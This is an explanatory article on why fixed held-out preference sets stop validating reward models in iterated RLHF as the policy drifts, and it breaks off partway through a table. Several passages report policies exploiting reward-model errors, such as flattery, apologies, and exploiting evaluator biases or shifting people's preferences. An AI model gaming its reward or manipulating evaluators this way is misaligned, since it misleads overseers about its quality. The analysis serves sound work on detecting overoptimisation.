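# Validating reward models in iterated RLHF when the policy keeps changing the data

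## Iterated RLHF and its validation sets

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on human judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The method works only to the extent that these scores agree with what people would choose. Developers check this agreement on a held-out preference set, a collection of comparisons kept out of training and used only for testing. Iterated RLHF repeats the whole procedure, with the improved language model supplying new answers each time. The check then becomes less reliable, because the language model keeps changing while the test comparisons stay the same.

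### One round

RLHF researchers call the language model the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. Given a prompt $x$, the policy $\pi$ assigns every possible response $y$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ and answers by sampling from that distribution. A round usually starts with a policy that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example answers.

The policy produces two responses to each prompt and someone marks the better one. The prompt, the two responses and the label make a preference pair. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected such pairs for an early assistant. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with the model, saw two candidate replies at each turn and picked the more helpful one. In a separate task, they tried to provoke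 bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. Many developers buy preference data from vendors; Lambert, in *Preference Data*, gives a six-week contract with weekly deliveries as a typical case. A model can also do the labelling. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, trained a preference model on public datasets and used it to label new pairs, since open-source projects can rarely afford human labels.

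Next, the developers fit the reward model $r$, usually a language model with an extra output layer that returns one number for a prompt and a response. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects the numbers to the labels:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))\big)}$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance that the labeller prefers $y_1$. A lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so a raw score of 3.1 means nothing by itself, and scores from two different reward models are not comparable until someone puts them on a common scale. Training minimises the loss

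$$-\log P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x)$$

averaged over the preference pairs, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. If the reward model gives the chosen response a two-point lead, the loss is 0.13; if it gives the rejected response that lead, the loss is 2.13. Confident mistakes therefore cost far more than hesitant ones.

The last step changes the policy. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples responses, scores them with the reward model and shifts probability towards the high scorers. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically the fine-tuned model from which training began, so that the quantity to maximise is

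$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The second expression is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two policies are identical. At 1 nat, a typical response from the new policy is about 2.7 times as probable as under the reference policy; at 25 nats, it is about 70 billion times as probable. Divergences this large are ordinary in RLHF. Dong and colleagues point out that the average probability ratio in Anthropic's runs exceeded $e^{25}$.

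The penalty is often very weak. Bai and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001 with divergences typically below 100 nats, so it usually subtracted at most about a tenth of a point of reward, and they suspected it was unnecessary. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, varied the coefficient and found that it acted like early stopping. A larger coefficient made the policy settle at a shorter KL distance but did not change its true quality at a given distance. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Nothing in the formula measures whether the reward model is right about the responses the policy is moving towards.

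Best-of-N sampling can also optimise against the reward model, without training the policy. It draws $N$ responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Researchers like it because it takes little compute and its KL distance from the original policy has an exact closed form, $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is about 6 nats for $N = 1{,}000$.

### From one round to a loop

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) write the iterated RLHF loop as an algorithm in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In round $k$, the previous policy $\pi_{k-1}$ generates pairs of responses, a labeller judges them, a new reward model trains on the labels, and optimisation against that reward model yields $\pi_k$. Several choices remain open, including whether the reward model trains on all comparisons so far or only the latest ones, and whether the policy restarts from the fine-tuned checkpoint or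 continues from $\pi_{k-1}$.

Bai and colleagues pooled old and new comparisons and retrained both the reward model and the policy roughly once a week for about five weeks. Meta's Llama 2 project did something similar and, according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), kept 1.5 million open-source comparisons in the mixture throughout. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes what is probably the longest documented run in production, with 15 versions of a social chat model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger and fresh user traffic feeding each version. All these projects iterate because a reward model is least reliable on the high-scoring responses that an optimised policy produces, and new comparisons add training data for those responses.

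The terms for these settings are used inconsistently. In *offline* RLHF, as Dong and colleagues define it, nobody collects further preference labels once training has begun. *Iterated* RLHF collects them in large batches between policy updates. Strictly *online* RLHF updates the policy after every pair, and *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) distinguishes it from iterated RLHF on that basis. Many authors do not make this distinction. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) gives "Iterated-RLHF" and "Online-RLHF" as two names for one procedure, and Bai and colleagues call their weekly retraining "online" while admitting that the usage is unconventional.

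A different use of "online" causes more confusion. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, place training runs on a scale from offline to online by how often they refresh the copy of the policy that generates responses, from only once before training to after every update. In their instruction-following experiments, an off-the-shelf reward model stays fixed throughout, so a run can be fully online in this sense without anyone collecting new comparison labels, which are what matter for validating a reward model.

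"On-policy" is also used loosely. Strictly, it describes responses sampled from the current policy, and "off-policy" describes responses from an earlier or different one. Lambert notes that people who work with preference data often use "on-policy" for responses from any model in the current family. A set of comparisons can therefore count as on-policy in the looser sense even when optimisation has made the current policy very different from the one that produced the responses.

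### What accuracy measures

The usual score for a reward model is its accuracy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define it for a prompt $x$ and a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over pairs of responses:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{x,\mathcal{D}}(r) = \Pr_{\{y,y'\} \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\operatorname{sign}\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big) = \operatorname{sign}\big(r^*(x,y) - r^*(x,y')\big)\Big]$$

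Here $r^*$ is the true reward, and accuracy over a set of prompts is the average. Nobody observes $r^*$ outside simulations, so a label stands in for it. Accuracy is then the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response the labeller preferred, and random guessing would get 50%.

People tend to drop the subscript $\mathcal{D}$ when they quote a reward model's accuracy, but the figure can't be interpreted without knowing which pairs it was measured on. Bai and colleagues tested one reward model on three sets of pairs. It scored 74% on responses from their initial models, 70% on responses selected by best-of-N sampling, and 67% on responses from their RLHF policies. They interpret the decline as a sign that better responses are harder to tell apart. This is plausible, but the reward model may also have learned less about those kinds of responses, and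 the figures alone can't separate the two explanations.

The labels matter as much as the responses. In an experiment on user traffic, Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair. One of their reward models reached 60% when the test label came from one annotator picked at random, and 71% on pairs where all three agreed. It had improved on its untrained starting point by about one point against the random labels and by four points on the unanimous pairs, so noisy labels had hidden most of the improvement. Unanimous pairs are presumably also easier, so the 71% doesn't measure the model's skill on the full traffic. Scores near 100% are unrealistic on human comparisons, since Anthropic's researchers agreed with the company's crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

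Razin and colleagues observe that, during training, the reward model scores only the current policy's responses to the training prompts. Its accuracy on pairs of other responses can therefore be misleading. Even its accuracy on pairs of the current policy's responses to those prompts may not predict how good the trained policy will be.

### What developers decide with the held-out set

Developers normally hold out a random sample of the comparisons they have just collected. Bai and colleagues held out 5% in their standard split, and Gao and colleagues held out 10%. The most obvious use of the held-out set is to choose among reward models that differ in size or training data. Developers then train the policy with the one that has the highest held-out accuracy or the lowest held-out loss.

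The held-out set can also help decide when to stop optimising. Calibration is useful for this, while accuracy is little help. A reward model is well calibrated if its Bradley–Terry probabilities match how often people choose each response. Bai and colleagues made a second split, with 35% held out, to measure this more precisely. If the model is well calibrated, a rise in the policy's average score can be converted into a predicted win rate against the old policy. They add that this holds only while the scores stay within the range that the calibration test covered.

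Some teams hold out prompts instead of pairs. Lanchantin and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest length-adjusted reward on 470 held-out examples. This shows whether a policy's gains carry over to new prompts, but it cannot reveal errors in the reward model, since the same reward model does the scoring.

Finally, developers use held-out pairs to check whether the newest reward model improves on the last one. Sampling error starts to matter in this comparison. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of an accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent items as $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, with a 95% interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side. At 75% accuracy on 1,000 pairs, the standard error is 1.37 percentage points and the interval is about ±2.7 points. Halving the interval takes four times as many pairs.

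Pairs that share a prompt are not independent, so the formula can understate the error. On one reading-comprehension benchmark with many questions per passage, Miller found that the corrected standard error was about three times the naive one. Testing two reward models on the same pairs makes their difference more precise, because they tend to get the same pairs wrong and a pair-by-pair comparison cancels part of the noise. If both score 75% and their results correlate at 0.5, the interval on their difference is plus or minus 2.7 points on a shared set of 1,000 pairs, compared with 3.8 points on two separate sets of that size. This is a good statistical reason to keep one old test set and run every new reward model on it. However, the interval covers only the random error from sampling pairs from $\mathcal{D}$. It excludes any error from testing on the wrong $\mathcal{D}$, which more pairs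 of the same kind will not reduce.

### Experiments with a known true reward

Measuring how far a reward model goes wrong on an optimised policy takes many human labels, because people have to judge the policy's responses at many points during training. Gao and colleagues replaced the human labellers with a large reward model, called the *gold* reward model, and most later work has done the same. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred, and trained smaller *proxy* reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the pairs. They then optimised a policy against a proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-N, and scored the resulting responses with both models.

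The gold model can score any response, so the "true" reward is available at every step. At first the proxy and gold scores rise together. Later the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score stalls and then falls, a stage known as overoptimisation.

Wolf and colleagues applied the design to four rounds of iterated RLHF, using a gold model with 7 billion parameters, proxies with 70 and 160 million, and new labels on 1,000 instructions in each round. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, updated it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They capped KL divergence rather than penalizing it, as others do. In one version, they also drew the gold model's labels at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities to imitate the inconsistency of human judges; the original experiment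 had no such noise.

These experiments measure how well a small model has learned to imitate a large one. The gold model's mistakes about human preferences count as truth, so if the proxy model shares them, it will look safer than it would if people were the judges. The design provides good evidence about the general form of the problem and lets researchers compare remedies under equal conditions, but its numbers do not carry over directly to reward models trained on human labels.

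In the loop that Wolf and colleagues describe, $\pi_{k-1}$ generates all the responses compared in round $k$, including those that developers set aside for testing. After the reward model passes its test, optimisation produces $\pi_k$, whose responses are the ones that matter but have not been labelled. Even a new test set is therefore one policy behind by the end of the round, and a set from round 1 is $k$ policies behind.

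## Why a fixed preference set stops describing the current policy

When optimisation begins, a reward model is equally accurate on old and current responses because both come from the same policy. The two accuracies can differ as soon as the policy changes.

### The best fit on old responses

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the separation with two values of one loss. Let $P_\pi$ be the distribution of preference pairs that results when people compare two responses sampled from $\pi$. The expected loss of a reward model with parameters $\theta$ is

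$$L_{\pi}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r) \sim P_\pi}\Big[-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\Big], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This is the ordinary Bradley–Terry training loss with the sampling policy written in. Training on a very large set of old comparisons leads to $\theta_{\text{old}}$, the parameters with the lowest loss under the old policy. Optimisation now needs scores for responses from the new policy, and the best parameters for those are $\theta_{\text{new}}$. By the definition of a minimum,

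$$L_{\pi_{\text{new}}}(\theta_{\text{old}}) \;\ge\; L_{\pi_{\text{new}}}(\theta_{\text{new}})$$

Collecting more old comparisons does not close this gap, because they only bring the estimate closer to $\theta_{\text{old}}$, which is the wrong target. The estimate is therefore statistically inconsistent.

For example, suppose people prefer longer answers up to 300 words and shorter ones beyond that, and the reward model can only score an answer by multiplying its word count by a constant. The old policy writes between 50 and 300 words, so the best constant is positive and the reward model ranks every pair correctly. Optimisation then pushes answers to between 300 and 600 words, where the reward model ranks every pair wrongly. A million more comparisons of short answers would not fix this, because the best constant for them would still be positive.

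The argument assumes that no setting of the parameters reproduces human preferences exactly, since one that did would minimise both losses. A reward model with billions of parameters is far more flexible than a multiple of the word count, but limited data makes this flexibility less helpful than it seems. A language model gives every possible response some probability, so unlimited old comparisons would eventually include the new policy's responses. But a response that the old policy gives once in a billion samples will not turn up in any set that people could label, and a flexible reward model can give it almost any score without changing the training loss.

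Ackermann and colleagues conclude that RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited labels and optimisation, because the reward model supplies the training signal. They illustrate this with a two-dimensional toy problem and a reward model with four hidden units. As the policy left the region where the reward model was accurate, the true reward rose and then fell.

Anyone validating a reward model should distinguish this gap from the change in one reward model's loss between old pairs and new ones. In one step of their error analysis, Ackermann and colleagues treat that change as positive whenever the policies differ, but it can be negative. If the new pairs have clearer winners, even a badly outdated reward model can have a lower loss on them than on the old ones. The inequality still holds, but it compares two reward models on the same new pairs, and an old held-out set contains none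 of those pairs.

### How large the error can become

The inequality says nothing about size. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, give an upper limit. They scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and write $\hat r$ for the learned reward and $r^*$ for the true one. If $D_{\text{old}}$ is the distribution of prompts and responses behind the reward model's training data and $D_{\text{new}}$ the distribution that the current policy produces, then

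$$\Big|\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{new}}}\big[\hat r - r^*\big]\Big| \;\le\; C\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{old}}}\big[(\hat r - r^*)^2\big]}, \qquad C = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{old}}}\left[\left(\frac{D_{\text{new}}}{D_{\text{old}}}\right)^{2}\right]}$$

The left side is how far the reward model misjudges the current policy's average quality. The right side is its typical error on old responses, multiplied by a coefficient that measures how far the policy has moved. The proof rewrites the average over new responses as a weighted average over old ones, then applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to separate the weights from the errors.

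$C$ is 1 when the distributions are identical. If flattering answers rise from 1% to 29% of responses and nothing else changes, $C$ is about 3, so a reward model with a typical error of 0.1 on old responses can be off by up to 0.3 on the new policy.

The coefficient $C$ grows quickly because it is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, where KL is the divergence of the new distribution from the old one. At 10 nats, $C$ is at least 148, so a typical error of 0.01 gives a bound of at least 1.48, on a scale where no error can exceed 1. The bound is therefore uninformative at the divergences ordinary in RLHF. Collecting comparisons from a more recent policy reduces $C$, which is the formal argument for iterating.

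The other factor is hard to measure. Tang and colleagues point out that developers can't normally determine the squared error against the true reward from preference labels, so they can't get a guarantee by putting held-out accuracy into the formula.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2025) warns that a reward model can fit its training data closely and still lead to a policy with high regret, which is the true reward a policy gives up compared with the best available policy. For example, suppose the old policy gives one bad kind of response once in 10,000 samples. Its true reward is 0, but the reward model scores it 1. Every other response has a true reward of 0.9 and is scored correctly. The root-mean-square error on the old policy's responses is only 0.01, but a policy that maximises the learned reward gives only the bad response, so its regret is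 0.9. A held-out set of 1,000 pairs from the old policy has an 82% chance of containing no example of the bad response.

Tang and colleagues' bound is exact in this case. With $C$ at 100, it limits the misjudgement to 1, and the reward model overrates the new policy by 1. By the same bound, a typical error below 0.001 on old responses would have been enough to keep the misjudgement below 0.1 at this distance.

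### Why optimisation favours the reward model's mistakes

If the policy drifted at random, it would come across underrated responses about as often as overrated ones. Optimisation against the reward model is different. The policy that maximises the learned reward minus the KL penalty has a known form, which Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, call an exponential tilt of the reference policy:

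$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The learned reward is the true reward plus an error, $\hat r = r^* + e$. If two responses are equally good but one has an error larger by $\Delta e$, the tilt multiplies the odds of that response relative to the other by $e^{\Delta e/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, an advantage of 0.37 points multiplies the odds by about 40, which is enough to raise the frequency of a behavior from 1% to 29%. In the Bradley–Terry model, 0.37 points corresponds to a preference probability of only 59%, so an error of this size would be hard to notice in the comparison data.

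As the penalty weakens (as $1/\beta$ grows), the mean of the error $e$ under the optimised policy also changes, at a rate equal to the covariance of $\hat r$ and $e$. If the errors are independent of true quality, that covariance is the variance of the errors, which is positive. A reward model's errors can therefore average zero on the reference policy's responses while the model still overrates, on average, the responses of every policy optimised against it.

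Real training runs stop short of the exact optimum but move towards it. Higuchi and colleagues note that small prediction error on reference data is not enough to control the value of the resulting policy, because the exponential can magnify mild errors where the reward is large. In their simplified model, where the true reward depends on a single hidden direction in the input, lowering $\beta$ increases reward but also makes errors in the learned reward more harmful, so only some values of $\beta$ balance the two well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, draws the lesson for validation that a reward model has to be reliable in the regions that optimisation moves the policy towards, where the original data may contain few or no responses.

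*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) documents a case in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy persistently exploited this, its scores went up, and the training run collapsed.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for changes in data caused by an algorithm's own behaviour. The paper's counterexample is a crash predictor trained in summer and later used on snowy roads. The predictor does not cause the snow, and snow is no more likely to fall where the predictor is weak. In RLHF, the reward model causes the shift, and its errors help determine the direction.

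### The flattery example

Suppose a reward model picks the better response in 80% of ordinary pairs but in only 30% of pairs that contain a flattering answer, so it usually scores the flattering answer above a better one. If 1% of the old policy's responses are flattering, about 2% of its pairs contain at least one flattering answer. If 29% of the current policy's responses are flattering, about half of its pairs do.

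| | Old held-out set | Current output |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs containing a flattering answer | 2% | 50% |
| Accuracy with the flaw | 79% | 55% |
| Accuracy after repairing the flaw | 80% | 80% |

The reward model's accuracy is $0.98 \times 80\% + 0.02 \times 30\% = 79\%$ on the old set and $0.5 \times 80\% + 0.5 \times 30\% = 55\%$ on current responses. A developer who looks only at the old set would think the reward model is respectable, though it now does little better than chance. The policy didn't have to move far to cause this drop, since the change in the share of flattering answers amounts to a KL divergence of 0.74 nats.

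Repairing the flaw raises accuracy by 25 points on current output and by one point on the old set. With 1,000 old pairs, the 95% interval around 79% is about ±2.5 points. If the flawed and repaired reward models are tested on the same pairs and their results correlate at 0.5, the interval around the difference in accuracy is also about ±2.5 points. Narrowing it to ±1 point would take roughly 6,300 pairs.

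The exception is a repair that changes only the flattering pairs. About ten results in 1,000 would then go from wrong to right and none from right to wrong, which would rarely happen by chance. But retraining usually changes other results too. At a correlation of 0.5, about 160 results in 1,000 change in one direction or the other, and the ten that matter are hard to distinguish from the rest.

Validating on the old set can also lead developers to choose the wrong reward model. A second model that keeps the flaw but gets 81.5% of ordinary pairs right would score 80.5% on the old set and beat the repaired model. On current output, it would score only 56%, compared with 80% for the repaired model.

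The old set does contain evidence of the flaw. Among 1,000 pairs, about 20 include a flattering answer, and the reward model gets around six of those right. Even 20 pairs are enough to distinguish 30% accuracy from 80%. But someone has to think of flattery and sort the pairs by it first, and the single accuracy figure gives no reason to. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) makes a related criticism of reward-model benchmarks, which give each reward model one score. A developer who edits a reward model needs to know which of the policy's behaviours will change, in which direction and by how much.

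This example uses invented rates and assumes that accuracy within each kind of pair stays constant as the policy changes. Real flaws will not divide neatly into two groups.

### Retraining and the moving target

The obvious response is to collect new comparisons and retrain. Researchers outside RLHF have studied whether doing this repeatedly ever stabilizes, under the name performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a navigation app that predicts the fastest route. Many drivers follow the prediction, the route becomes congested, and the prediction becomes wrong.

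The framework comes from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*. Let $D(\theta)$ be the distribution of data that appears after someone deploys a model with parameters $\theta$, and let $\ell$ be the loss on one data point. What matters after deployment is the performative risk,

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

in which the parameters appear twice, once in the loss and once in the data. For a reward model, $D(\theta)$ consists of comparisons between responses from the policy optimised against it. A held-out set from the previous round measures something else, namely the new reward model's loss on the data that the previous reward model brought about.

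A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data that results from deploying it returns the same model. The held-out set would then no longer go stale. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and small changes in the parameters cause sufficiently small changes in the data. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

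Wolf and colleagues apply the framework to iterated RLHF and conclude that the last condition generally fails, since a small change in the reward model can greatly change the optimised policy. Neural network losses are not normally strongly convex either. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) gives a possible example of such a large policy change. It interprets an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2024) as a case where a flawed reward moved the policy into a different style of answering that exploited human evaluators' biases and looked better to them than it was.

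Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model twice produces the same data. This is reasonable if every round restarts the policy from the fine-tuned checkpoint. But if each round continues from the last policy, the outcome also depends on earlier rounds, so identical reward models can lead to different policies.

In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, overoptimisation tended to decrease over the rounds, although some remained after the fourth. The evidence therefore does not prove that iteration fails, but it does mean that a developer cannot assume the old test set will become valid again after enough rounds.

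Performative risk measures how well the reward model predicts labels, so it can be low even when the policy's responses are bad, as long as they are easy to rank. Krueger and colleagues describe the equivalent problem in content recommendation, where a system can become more accurate by changing its audience into one that is easier to predict.

### Four kinds of change

So far the responses have been the only thing to change. In a running project the prompts, the difficulty of the comparisons and the labellers' standards change as well. The probability of a labelled pair has three factors, which help to keep these apart:

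$$P(x)\;\cdot\;\pi(y \mid x)\,\pi(y' \mid x)\;\cdot\;P(\text{label} \mid x, y, y')$$

Changing the policy affects the middle factor. The labels on old pairs remain correct, but those pairs become a poor sample of what the reward model has to score, so relabelling them would not help.

Prompts belong to the first factor. They change as users ask about new things and as a better assistant attracts harder requests. In a conversation, the prompt for the third turn also includes the model's own first two replies, so a new policy changes the prompts even if users behave exactly as before. Tang and colleagues show that their coefficient $C$ is at most the product of one coefficient for prompts and another for the policy. If each is 3, the limit on the error can be nine times the typical error on old data.

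The third factor is labellers' standards. A company may rewrite its guidelines or switch vendors, and labellers used to good answers may become stricter. The old labels themselves then go out of date, and relabelling a sample of old pairs would reveal this. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) traces how systematic shifts in judgement caused by raters' state enter the reward model through ordinary Bradley–Terry training. Optimisation then multiplies the odds of the favoured responses by the same exponential factor as any other reward error. The policy may also influence the standards. Krueger and colleagues warn that a system trained on human feedback could improve its results by making people's preferences easier to satisfy. They tested this on simulated news readers, which is weak evidence of how strongly paid labellers would be affected.

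The difficulty of a comparison depends on how close the two responses are in quality, and it can change a reward model's accuracy even when the quality of its scores stays the same. Suppose labellers choose the truly better response 80% of the time on old pairs, but only 65% of the time on pairs from the new policy, because those responses are closer in quality. A perfect reward model's agreement with the labels would also fall from 80% to 65%. Lower accuracy on fresh comparisons is therefore weak evidence that a reward model has deteriorated, unless one also knows the highest accuracy any reward model could have reached on them.

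Experiments with a gold reward model avoid part of this confusion. The gold model stays the same and the prompts usually come from one fixed dataset, so only the responses and the difficulty of comparing them change. Such experiments probably understate how many things go out of date in a real project.

### Would a pairwise preference model age better?

Some researchers would replace the reward model with a pairwise preference model, which takes both responses as input and returns the probability that a person prefers the first, without scoring either separately. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) argue that a preference model depends much less on the policy that supplied its training data than a reward model does, and that developers could keep it and add to it each round instead of completely retraining it, as they must with a reward model.

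The theoretical part of the claim is sound. If Bradley–Terry scores cannot reproduce people's preferences exactly, the best-fitting scores provably depend on which policy produced the responses. Such preferences can arise easily. For example, three people, each with a consistent ranking of responses A, B and C, can together prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one.

Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two times in three. No set of scores can represent this cycle, so the best-fitting scores depend on how often the policy samples each response. If nearly all responses are B, the best scores put A above B and correctly imply that people prefer A two times in three. If nearly all responses are C, the best scores put B at the top and A at the bottom, and imply that people prefer A to B only 20% of the time, even though their preferences haven't changed. A bigger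 network would not help, because it would still give each response a single score. A pairwise model can learn the three probabilities separately, and with unlimited data it gets them right under any policy that sometimes gives all three responses.

The pairwise model's advantage shrinks when data is limited. If A and B each make up 1% of responses, only two pairs in 10,000 compare A with B, so the model has almost no data on the comparison that the scores got wrong. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that a learned preference model may still depend on the data distribution, and they present its lower sensitivity as a general expectation. Their main experiments do not test this expectation, because they compare trained policies on a summarisation task. They also say that the comparison with standard RLHF was not meant to show that either approach is superior.

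The pairwise design therefore removes one cause of staleness, the forced compromise between scores, but it does not help with rare responses. A pairwise model trained on a set with 2% flattering pairs can learn the same bias towards flattery as a reward model, and it would also score 79% on the old test set and 55% on current output.

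## How far reward models fall behind when the true reward is known

The drop from 79% to 55% in the flattery example came from invented rates. Researchers can measure real drops when they use a gold reward model to supply the true reward, or when the task is simple enough for a program to compute the true reward.

### The rise and fall of the true score

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements in 2022. They plotted the gold score against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and found one formula that fitted best-of-N sampling and another that fitted reinforcement learning (RL):

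$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The score starts at 0 by definition. The coefficient $\alpha$ controls the early rise and $\beta$ controls how strongly the reward model's errors pull the score back down. Their values depend on the optimisation method and the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peaks:

| | Best-of-N | RL |
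|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $\alpha / 2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Gold score at the peak | $\alpha^2 / 4\beta$ | $\beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | $\alpha / \beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

For example, if $\alpha$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.15, the gain from best-of-N peaks at $d = 2$, or 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples per prompt, and falls to zero at 16 nats. Under these formulas, the policy always loses its whole gain at four times the peak's KL divergence with best-of-N and at about 7.4 times with RL.

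Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to $N = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the scores up to $N = 60{,}000$. The RL formula probably fails near the origin, where its slope is infinite. KL distances are also not comparable between the two methods, because RL uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gold score.

The fall in true reward matters more for validation than the shortfall before it. Suppose a reward model's errors were normally distributed noise, independent of quality, with a third of the variance of the true reward. Choosing responses by their scores would then deliver only 75% of the predicted gain, but the true reward would keep rising. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, and they read $\beta$ as mostly a measure of the reward model's failure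 on such responses. The value of $\beta$ shrank steadily as they made the reward model larger.

One example uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, a small proxy reward model picked "A sponge". With 100 samples, it picked an answer about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. With 30,000 samples, it picked a description of a pothole. The gold model scored that answer 0.55, higher than the sponge, so the "true" reward is also flawed.

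### How much optimisation a set of comparisons supports

Gao and colleagues' formulas contain no term for the number of comparisons. More data gave better gold scores, and below about 2,000 comparisons their reward models were barely better than chance, but they found no clean rule. Aouad and colleagues supplied one in September 2026. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted KL divergence in nats, the achievable gain grows roughly as

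$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

Their derivation treats the true rewards of responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy within $K$ nats of its starting point can then gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, however good its information is. The data also limit the gain, because comparisons give no information about responses outside them, so the policy can do no better than choose the best compared response. $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses, of which a fraction $p$ suits any given prompt, and the best of those exceeds the average by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$. The gain can't exceed the smaller of the two limits.

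To locate the peak, the permitted divergence should grow like $\log(pM)$, since a smaller limit leaves information unused and a larger one risks overoptimisation. With $p = 1$, that is 6.9 nats for 1,000 comparisons and 12.6 for 300,000. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the ceiling by only 41%. These numbers shouldn't be taken literally as training limits, because a real reward model generalises between similar responses and the derivation assumes it doesn't. The rule also describes only a ceiling, so the earlier curves are still needed to describe the decline.

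To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each could reach with up to 8,192 samples per prompt. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation and $\log M$ explained 99.0%, too close to tell apart. A linear fit in $M$ explained 57%. For the larger proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit better when the labels were free of noise. When a third of the labels were randomly reversed, the fit was looser but the trend remained.

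The rule offers little guidance for iterated RLHF because it assumes that developers choose which pairs to compare without any information about their rewards, whereas a policy from a later round produces responses that an earlier reward model scores highly. The experiments also involved only selecting or reweighting samples from one fixed policy. Reweighting 8,192 samples cannot produce a divergence above about 9 nats, which is well below what RL often reaches.

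### A frozen reward model on fresh responses

A falling gold score shows that the policy got worse, but not how accurate the reward model is on the policy's current responses. *D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) measured that accuracy directly on four tasks with a computable reward.

| Task | What earns reward | Comparisons added when updating |
|---|---|---|
| Word Collector | Using as many as possible of 30 common words in a short answer | 4,000 |
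| Unique Nouns | The number of different nouns in 50 tokens | 1,000 |
| Contrastive Distillation | Text that is probable under a large language model and improbable under a small one | 2,000 |
| Math Expressions | Working that stays close to the one correct step-by-step solution | 2,000 |

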